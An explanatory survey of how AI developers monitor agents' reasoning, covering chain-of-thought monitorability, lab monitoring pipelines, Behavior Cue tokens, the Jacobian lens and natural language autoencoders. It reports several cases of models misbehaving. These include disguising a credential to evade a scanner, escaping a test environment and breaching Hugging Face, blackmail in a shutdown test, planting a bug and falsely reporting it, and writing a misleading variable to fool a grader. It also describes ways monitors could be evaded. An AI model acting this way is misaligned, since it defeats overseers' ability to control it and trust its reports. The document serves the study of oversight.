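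Scripted thoughts are also easy to check. A ball is always a "ball" in BabyAI, so a search for a few words would find most forbidden plans. The same search could miss the plan of an agent with access to a company's files if the agent described deleting a backup as "freeing space in the archive". The BabyAI agent also had nothing to gain from a misleading thought, because its training rewarded only imitation. The experiment shows that an agent can be built to act on readable thoughts, but not whether an agent that learned its thoughts another way would keep them informative.

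### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Today's language-model agents learned to think in a different way. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, and developers train them with reinforcement learning that mainly rewards the final result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this creates an opportunity for oversight. If training penalises answers that reveal bad intentions but does not grade the reasoning, the reasoning may still reveal those intentions. Their paper has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others.

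The main argument starts from the transformer, the layered design behind nearly all large language models. While a transformer computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The last layer's results can reach the first layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back as input. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text.

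Suppose, for example, that a model has 100 layers, each layer can perform one step of reasoning, and a task needs 250 steps in sequence. One pass through the model covers at most 100 steps, so the model has to write down an intermediate result at least twice before it can finish.

That alone doesn't make the text readable, since a model could in theory use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues argue that models normally don't, because they first learn to predict human writing and keep its patterns when they reason. From these two premises, the researchers conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can understand it by default.

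The argument for safety also requires that the worst actions be hard. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for plans that require foresight and concealment, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, but they call it an open question. It is clearly false for some serious mistakes, such as deleting the storage company's backups, which takes a single command and very little thought. Even on a hard task, the model needs to write down only some of its reasoning, so the incriminating part may never appear. In later experiments, models' written reasoning sometimes omitted what had influenced their answers.

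On easier tasks, the overseer depends on the model's tendency to think out loud even when it doesn't have to. This tendency has been useful in practice. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, or explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. A monitor can catch such cases, but a chain of thought that shows no sign of a problem on an easy task is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

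### Why the opportunity is fragile

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because each premise depends on how developers currently build and train models. Models learn to write readable English from human text. As developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning that rewards only results, training does less to keep their writing legible, and earlier experiments found that language models trained this way can drift from normal English.

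Developers can also make the written reasoning less reliable by grading it. A model that loses reward for writing "Let's hack" may stop hacking, or it may just stop writing the sentence. OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning while training some of its recent models. After investigating, it was less worried about those particular incidents, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. Training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters often produce both. If developers use a monitor to find loopholes and then repair their training environments, the behaviour that remains after many rounds may be the kind the monitor misses.

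A change of architecture would undermine the argument more directly. Fortune (2026) describes reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, uses "recurrent depth", so that part of its reasoning is not in natural language. In this looped design, activations can pass through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. In the invented example, three loops through 100 layers would cover all 250 steps with no intermediate text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused the publication that first reported this of causing undue alarm, and said OpenAI had placed limits on the looped design. Whatever the cause, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, meaning an overseer can tell less about its behaviour from what she can observe.

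Grading a model's chain of thought might make the model behave better, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a large improvement in behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to score how easy the written reasoning is to follow and how much of the reasoning behind the answer it includes. OpenAI has since released many of its own monitorability tests and added results to the published safety reports for several older models.

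### How laboratories read their agents' reasoning in 2026

Laboratories now rely on this kind of monitoring for their own agents, mostly using other models to read the text. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent typically reviews another's actions and the text in which it plans them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* claims that monitoring an agent's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

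OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the method most similar to Precrime Intervention. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model that could work for very long periods, after it repeatedly worked around restrictions. In one case, the model disguised a credential and wrote in its reasoning that the disguise was meant to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI then added a monitor that checks the whole run, as it happens, for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. A false alarm therefore only interrupts the task, whereas a false alarm in Hu and Clune's method ends it.

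In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a larger monitoring system for training and testing. Detectors check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use and whatever reasoning is available. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the software pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

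By late October, OpenAI had changed the order of its checks for some of its most sensitive work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the activation detectors and are checked directly by a model. The model reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. For other activity, the detectors come first, and OpenAI also sends the model a random 5% of what they don't flag.

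OpenAI tested the system on a replay of a July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time for a person to intervene. But OpenAI designed the system after studying the incident, and the system combines several kinds of evidence, so the replay does not show how much the written reasoning contributed.

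Anthropic relies more on review after the event, which can reveal patterns but comes too late to stop the actions it finds. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes an automated system in which weaker models review transcripts of internal use, with some traffic sampled at only 0.2%. A separate monitor searches training data for signs that a model is cheating to earn reward. Anthropic says it does not train its models against that monitor, which avoids one of the pressures that Korbak and colleagues warn about.

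### Training a model to mark its decisions

A monitor that reads free-form reasoning has to find where decisions occur in thousands of words. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) train a model to mark those places by writing special tokens, called Behavior Cues, immediately before certain behaviours. An "answer" cue comes before the answer the model would give at that point, and appears again whenever that answer changes. After each answer, a "continue" cue introduces more reasoning or a "stop" cue ends it.

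Monitoring software can find the cues with a simple text search, without access to the model's activations. It can also replace "continue" with "stop", or the reverse, and let the model carry on from there.

To create training examples, Cui and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning after each step, made it answer immediately and recorded the answer. They then inserted these answers into the original reasoning wherever the answer had changed, and trained the model on the combined text. Prompting alone did not work, because ordinary models tend to stick with any answer already in their reasoning. In one check, an ordinary model repeated the first answer 73% of the time, even when given the reasoning that led the trained model to a different one.

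The researchers tested the method with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, on competition mathematics, a text game about cooking, and a grid world with hazards such as lava and water. Neither model performed worse on any of them, and Qwen's mathematics score rose from 62.5% to 69.2%. To test control, they swapped 100 cues of each kind for their opposites and measured how often the model complied.

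| Task and model | Obeyed a forced "continue" | Obeyed a forced "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen | 30.9% | 100% |
| Mathematics, GLM | 34.4% | 100% |
| Cooking game, Qwen | 84.0% | 55.0% |
| Cooking game, GLM | 75.5% | 63.5% |
| Hazard grid, Qwen | 97.0% | 100% |
| Hazard grid, GLM | 87.0% | 98.0% |

In mathematics, the overseer can reliably end the reasoning but can't reliably prolong it. Prolonging it also rarely helps. When Qwen continued, it never changed its answer, and GLM changed its answer in only 16% of cases. An overseer who suspects a mistake would need to tell the model what is wrong, which these cues don't let her do.

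The first use of the cues was to save computing power. Cui and colleagues trained a non-reasoning model to stop the reasoning model as soon as it had found the right answer or was clearly making no progress. This removed up to 50% of the wasted reasoning tokens, meaning those produced after the correct answer or in an attempt that never finds one.

The monitor achieved this when given only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them. When given the full reasoning, it learned to wait until the model was about to stop anyway, which saved much less on hopeless attempts. Cui and colleagues trained each monitor only once and tested it on previously recorded reasoning, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

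The safety test used the hazard grid, where too many forbidden steps end in failure. A language-model monitor was unreliable at recognising unsafe actions. At the end of training, its F1, a score that is high only if a monitor catches most unsafe actions and raises few false alarms, was 60% with cues and 48% without them. The researchers then used a rule-based monitor, built from the recorded outcomes of earlier actions, which had an F1 of 99.54%. When the model chose an unsafe move, this monitor substituted the last safe move that appeared after an "answer" cue, or no move if there was none. It found a safe alternative in more than 80% of these cases, and the success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

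Much of that gain must come from the rules, since the model with cues but no monitor also succeeded 46% of the time. A monitor that blocked every unsafe move would also keep the agent within its limit, but Cui and colleagues did not include one for comparison. With the cues, the monitor can also keep the agent moving by using an option the model has already considered, instead of making it start again.

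For the storage agent, the cues might reveal that it considered moving the folder to cheaper storage before settling on deletion, and the software could choose the move instead. But someone would still have to write a rule that identifies the deletion as unsafe, which is much harder than listing lava tiles. The method also works better for short answers, such as a single command, than for long ones, such as a program. The cues show what the agent is about to do, but not why. Cui and colleagues describe them as strong habits, not guarantees, and tested them on models that had no incentive to hide an answer.

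## Reading the concepts a model holds but does not say

An agent's written reasoning can omit the idea that matters most. The storage agent's reasoning, for example, never mentioned "backup". An overseer can look for such ideas in the model's activations, which exist whether or not the model writes anything down. This works on already trained models and requires no concept layer or special markers in the text.

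The word list in the spider example came from the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

An older tool, the logit lens, decodes an activation from an earlier layer as if the remaining layers did nothing. It applies W_U, the fixed matrix that turns a model's last activation into word scores, directly to the earlier activation. This works fairly well near the end of the network, but earlier layers arrange the same information differently, so the resulting words are often gibberish.

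The Jacobian lens first translates the earlier activation into the arrangement of the last layer. Building and using the translation takes three steps:

1. For one prompt, the software calculates how a tiny change in each number of the activation would change each number in the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian matrix.
2. It averages the tables over token positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. The result is a single matrix, J, for each layer.
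3. To read an activation *h*, it multiplies *h* by J and then treats the result as the model would treat its last activation.

In symbols:

J = average of (change in the final activation ÷ change in *h*)

word scores = softmax(W_U × norm(J × *h*))

Here, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 without changing their order. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

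Suppose a model has only two numbers in each activation. Its last layer keeps "spider" in the first number and "the" in the second, but an earlier layer has them the other way round. An early activation of (0.2, 0.9) therefore mostly means "spider". Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "spider" 0.2 and "the" 0.9. Changing the second number in the early layer changes the first number in the last layer, so J swaps the numbers back and the Jacobian lens correctly ranks "spider" above "the".

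Averaging across texts matters because changing an activation can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one text. Effects that recur across unrelated texts show what the activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later. Averaging over just ten prompts was enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the logit lens at finding hidden steps in a model's reasoning.

A lens can predict the model's answer well without showing the steps that led to it. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which learns a translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. On a question that required identifying Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Yet the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token.

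People outside Anthropic have obtained similar readouts. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. On one prompt with a known answer, about the animal that spins webs, the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, whereas the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, also replicated some of the findings on an open model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a set of responses Anthropic invited.

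### What the J-space contains

The lens assigns one pattern to each word in the vocabulary, which gives more patterns than there are numbers in an activation. Combining enough of them could rebuild almost any activation, which would explain nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations one can build by adding together only a few patterns, usually at most 25, with no negative amounts. Any activation then consists of its closest match in the J-space plus a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than about 10% of the variation in the activations.

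Dehaene and colleagues suggest treating the 25 active patterns as something closer to a single state of mind, since they are not 25 separate thoughts. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the readout at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readout within the first few items, including animals it had not reached yet. An overseer who sees "whale" in a readout therefore can't conclude that the model is considering whales, since the word may be there due to a related one such as "shark".

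### Swapping one concept for another

To swap "spider" for "ant", the software measures how much of each concept's pattern the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 50 questions that each depend on one unstated concept. The model's top answer changed to the one implied by the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

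Swapping the "spider" pattern took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly. If the "spider" swap worked only because that pattern already contains some of the pattern for "eight", it would be editing the answer and not the reasoning, and both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also estimated patterns for the hidden concepts without using the lens, and split each pattern into its J-space part and the remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder, which made up most of the pattern, changed it 28% of the time, and only 6% when they held the concept's J-space part fixed. The hidden concepts therefore affected the answers mainly through the small, readable J-space part.

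The swaps were less reliable when the researchers tried to change several kinds of answer with the same edit. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent in the model's answers. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps produced the intended answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps failed most often when the original concept had been weak in the readout, so an overseer has more reason to expect an edit to work when the concept is prominent.

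Two further experiments show when the readout is relevant to what the model does. In one, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". In the other, the model read text with fixed-length lines and the researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Is the concept in the readout? | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
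| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None; the model writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | None; the model still notices an inserted French sentence |
| State the line length | Yes | 46 becomes 65 |
| Continue the text with lines of the same length | No | None; the lines break in the same place |

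The readout can include a concept that the model isn't using for its current task, as it did with "Spanish" when the model continued the passage. It can also omit a property that guides the model, as it did with the line length. So the storage agent might have recognised the folder as a backup even if "backup" had been missing from its readout.

### Abilities that fail without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space during fourteen kinds of task to find out what else depends on it. At each token, across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active patterns, except those for words the model was likely to say next.

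Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. With the strongest suppression, its accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step dropped almost to zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

Mathematics problems were much less affected when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to writing putting intermediate results on the page, which leaves the model less to hold internally. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that models use their chain of thought as working memory. It also suggests that the lens complements chain-of-thought monitoring, because it is most useful for steps the model doesn't write down.

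### Recognising a test

One alignment test places the model in an invented company as an email assistant. The model learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Anthropic says that earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this situation, but that Sonnet 4.5 never does.

Gurnee and colleagues read Sonnet's activations as it processed the emails, before it wrote anything. They found the concepts "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. The activations early in the prompt had already contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as staged.

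A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. To check this, the researchers removed the patterns for 28 words and fragments, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13, or 7%.

In most of the edited runs, the model still refused because it considered blackmail wrong, so recognising the test was only one cause of its good behaviour. The researchers compared runs with and without the edit, but a third set, with 28 unrelated patterns removed, would have shown whether disturbing the model in itself caused some of the blackmail.

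They also turned the readout into a general score for test recognition by comparing how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" register with how strongly 100 unrelated words do. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts as places where the model recognized a test without saying so. The score separated those positions from 594 others with an AUROC of 0.853. That measures agreement between two readout tools, either of which could be wrong.

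A more independent check was to rewrite test prompts to look like real use. The score fell on all eleven sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. But real traffic also scores above zero. Only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary Claude.ai conversations, so a threshold that caught most tests would also flag many real conversations.

### Signs of deception in agents

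The lens can also give an early warning of deception. In an audit of Opus 4.6, an agent that had failed to find a bug in a codebase decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the agent changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the agent's text contained any hint of deception. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often the same words appear in honest runs.

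For a more systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues used models with implanted misbehaviour. One had trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and afterwards began to misbehave more broadly. They gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts, such as a request for a program to check credit-card numbers. When they made the answer begin with "I", the readout at that word included "secretly", "trick" and "fraud". An unmodified model's readout at the same word included "code", "request" and "prompt".

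Deception-related words such as "secretly" were already common in a version of the model that had trained on the documents but had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They may therefore reflect an association with cheating that the model learned from the documents, rather than a plan to sabotage this particular program. They still distinguish the altered model from the unmodified one, so they are useful for deciding which models to investigate.

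Another model had a hidden goal of exploiting flaws it believed the automated graders used in training had, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even when the question was 17 times 23, but never in the comparison model's readout. Neither word appeared in the logit lens readout. However, the researchers knew what they had implanted and searched for matching words. Someone without that knowledge would have to notice "bias" in a list of 25 entries that also contains "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

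### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons silently with the same patterns it uses to speak, changing what it would say at a given point should also change how it reasons there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

They had the model work on 10,000 tasks, cut each transcript off at a random turn, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To create a target answer, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then trained the model to give that answer from the transcript and question alone. Only the answer counted towards the training loss, so the model received no direct training on what to do in the task.

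The tests did not include the reflection question. In the first, the model had to summarise its progress after a transcript in which an agent had planted a bug. Another language model graded its dishonesty from 0 to 1, and the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the second, the model played roles with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks, and the average fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

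Words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" became more common in the readout. When the researchers removed 176 such patterns in the first test, the trained model's dishonesty rose back to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. This is strong evidence that the new concepts caused the improvement. In the second test, removing 63 patterns raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but the untrained model's also rose, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the effect was unrelated to the training.

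The method could help a developer teach a model a principle without demonstrating the right action in every situation. It also changes the signal that an overseer reads, so a reassuring word such as "honest" could become less informative.

### Concepts the word list misses

The basic lens has one entry per token, so it has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension, the template lens, that covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that led up to it without using it, then averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next. After some statistical adjustment, this average serves as the word's pattern.

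The template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, whereas the original lens became much less accurate as concepts got longer. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German. However, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

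A list of complete words can still contain too little information to show what a model was thinking. In one transcript, a user showed the model a scoring rule that rewarded even numbers and then asked for an odd one, and the model answered 42. An automated investigator had to determine, among other things, whether the model noticed that it had achieved a hidden goal. With the lens, the investigator found "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and it averaged 4.5 out of 10 on the claims about this transcript. With natural language autoencoders, it averaged 10. The comparison is biased towards the autoencoders because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used them, but three separate words are still not enough to establish that the model noticed it had achieved a hidden goal.

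The readouts are also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. The model may have nothing there that it could put into words, or J may approximate the many remaining layers too crudely. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token. Some readouts in the middle layers also make no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens.

The lens needs little enough computation to run on large numbers of transcripts, since each layer requires only one extra matrix multiplication before the usual calculation of word scores. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient for safety, and they warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it, much as the model continued a Spanish passage without relying on the word "Spanish". An agent that had deleted thousands of unused folders during training might delete the company's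 backups in the same way, with nothing in the readout to show why.

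## Translating a model's internal state into sentences

Sentences could clarify what a word list leaves ambiguous, such as what "backup" meant to the storage agent. Several research groups have trained language models to describe activations in sentences or to answer questions about them. How much an overseer can trust these descriptions and answers depends largely on what the training rewards.

### Sparse autoencoders

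The older baseline is the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. A sparse one compresses an activation into a short list of features. In a common design, it compares the activation with a dictionary of tens of thousands of patterns, keeps the few that match best and adds them up:

activation ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

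Training adjusts the patterns so that their sum comes as close as possible to the original activation. Nobody chooses the patterns beforehand, so researchers can find concepts they did not think to look for. But the patterns have no names, so a person or a language model has to read the passages where a pattern is most active and guess what those passages have in common. The dictionary may also have no pattern for the concept an overseer needs, and its output is still a list of patterns rather than sentences.

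### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary text. Their autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer writes an explanation of an activation, and a reconstructor must reproduce the original activation from that explanation alone.

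The software gives the verbalizer a prompt for a description and replaces the numbers for one of the prompt's tokens with the activation. The verbalizer then writes an explanation in four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which has only as many layers as the model needed to compute the activation, takes this explanation as input. A final learned calculation turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

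Training tries to reduce the average squared error:

error = average of ‖*h* − R(V(*h*))‖²

Here, *h* is the activation, V(*h*) is the explanation and R(V(*h*)) is the reconstruction. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the activation and those in the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns directly from this error, while the verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for explanations that lead to smaller errors.

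To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − error ÷ (error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the share is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would give a share of 1.

This objective doesn't require the explanations to be readable English. In some early runs, they turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the autoencoders explained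 about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The summaries are one model's guesses about another, and the researchers acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could still pass information through a hidden code in the wording. When the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes how a verbalizer and reconstructor trained together can develop private conventions, which can be detected by swapping in an independent reconstructor.

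Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. For example, "the house with the red door" can identify a house without describing what happens inside it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related method whose explanations identified the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. A good reconstruction is therefore not enough to make an explanation trustworthy. Because the explanations can also contain made-up details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other means.

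A sparse autoencoder applies a simple calculation to the activation, so it is less able to add content that isn't there than a verbalizer, which is a whole language model and could add its own inferences. But a verbalizer can express more. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, the sparse features showed individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

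### Three cases and how the researchers checked them

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the explanations of its internal state showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply. The prompt mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the explanations before that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted mentions of each language in the explanations of five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. Mentions of the coming reply's language appeared persistently, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

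This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found matching examples. This case has the strongest support of the three because the confirming evidence came from outside both the model and the autoencoder.

The second case came from a test in which the researchers had rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. According to the explanations, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer.

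To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and at the tool's result it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92. The graph supports the claim that the model had already calculated the answer, but does not show whether the model meant to mislead anyone. Deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

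The third case involved Claude Mythos Preview during training. The task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that run a stored set of commands. The model used one anyway and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, and the model did not mention this in its written output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the supporting experiment on a different model, Opus 4.6. The prompt asked for an odd number but included a rule rewarding even ones. Opus always gave an odd number without the rule and almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its internal state did. This shows that a reward can influence a model without appearing in its text, but it doesn't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing. A reviewer could also have caught the false variable by reading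 the script. The explanation adds a motive, which is the part with the least support.

### Editing an explanation to change the model

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, a person can edit an activation by rewriting its explanation:

1. The verbalizer explains an activation, and the person changes the text.
2. The reconstructor turns the original and edited explanations into two activations.
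3. The software subtracts the original reconstruction from the edited one.
4. It rescales the difference and adds it to the model's real activation.

In symbols, where Δ is the difference and α sets the strength of the edit:

new activation = *h* + α × ‖*h*‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

The reconstructions are imperfect, but taking their difference cancels any error they share.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends with "had to grab it". At the line break, the explanation indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". In the explanation, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With a strong enough edit, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But only about half the attempts succeeded, and some produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

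The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have made that word more likely without changing a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. On the prompt that rewards even numbers, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at the end of the scoring rule. They averaged the differences from five explanations and added the result at that one token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and it always answered with a number.

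The second result is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used, because the edit changed the meaning of the rule without introducing the desired answer. But the behaviour is fragile. Small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

With this method, an overseer of the storage agent could change "nobody needs this folder" to "the company needs this folder" without searching for a suitable pair of words to swap. If such edits succeeded about as often as in the rabbit experiment, she would still have to hold back the deletion until she had seen the agent's next choice.

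### Measuring unspoken test awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the explanations to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested without saying so. One explanation from the blackmail test included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although no such suspicion appeared in the model's reasoning in that transcript.

To quantify such observations, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then graded whether each explanation referred to a test. If any did, the researchers counted the transcript as test-aware. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

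By this measure, Anthropic reports test awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. The rate on real Claude.ai conversations was below 1%. Among 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the method flagged two, both of which were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's text never expressed suspicion of being tested.

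A transcript counts as test-aware if even one of its explanations is flagged, so the measure is sensitive to rare mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts with 50 explanations each would be miscounted as test-aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049). Checking 186 explanations by hand cannot rule out an error rate that low. The low rates on real use are therefore essential evidence that the higher rates reflect more than grader mistakes.

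Random sampling can also miss suspicion. If only 1% of a response's tokens show it, a sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. Something like this seems to have happened in the blackmail test, where the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the explanations revealed it. The remarks took up a small part of a long response, and even the explanations of tokens near them did not mention a test.

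The researchers could not check the measure against what the model believed, so they tested whether the measure changed in the expected direction. On six evaluations, steering the model towards recognising a test raised the measured rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, the rate fell or stayed the same, although some of the falls were small enough to be due to chance. They recommend using the rates to compare evaluations, since a rate of 20% does not mean the model is 20% confident it is in a test.

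Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would be simpler, but the question can prompt it to reconsider the whole transcript and notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model might lie.

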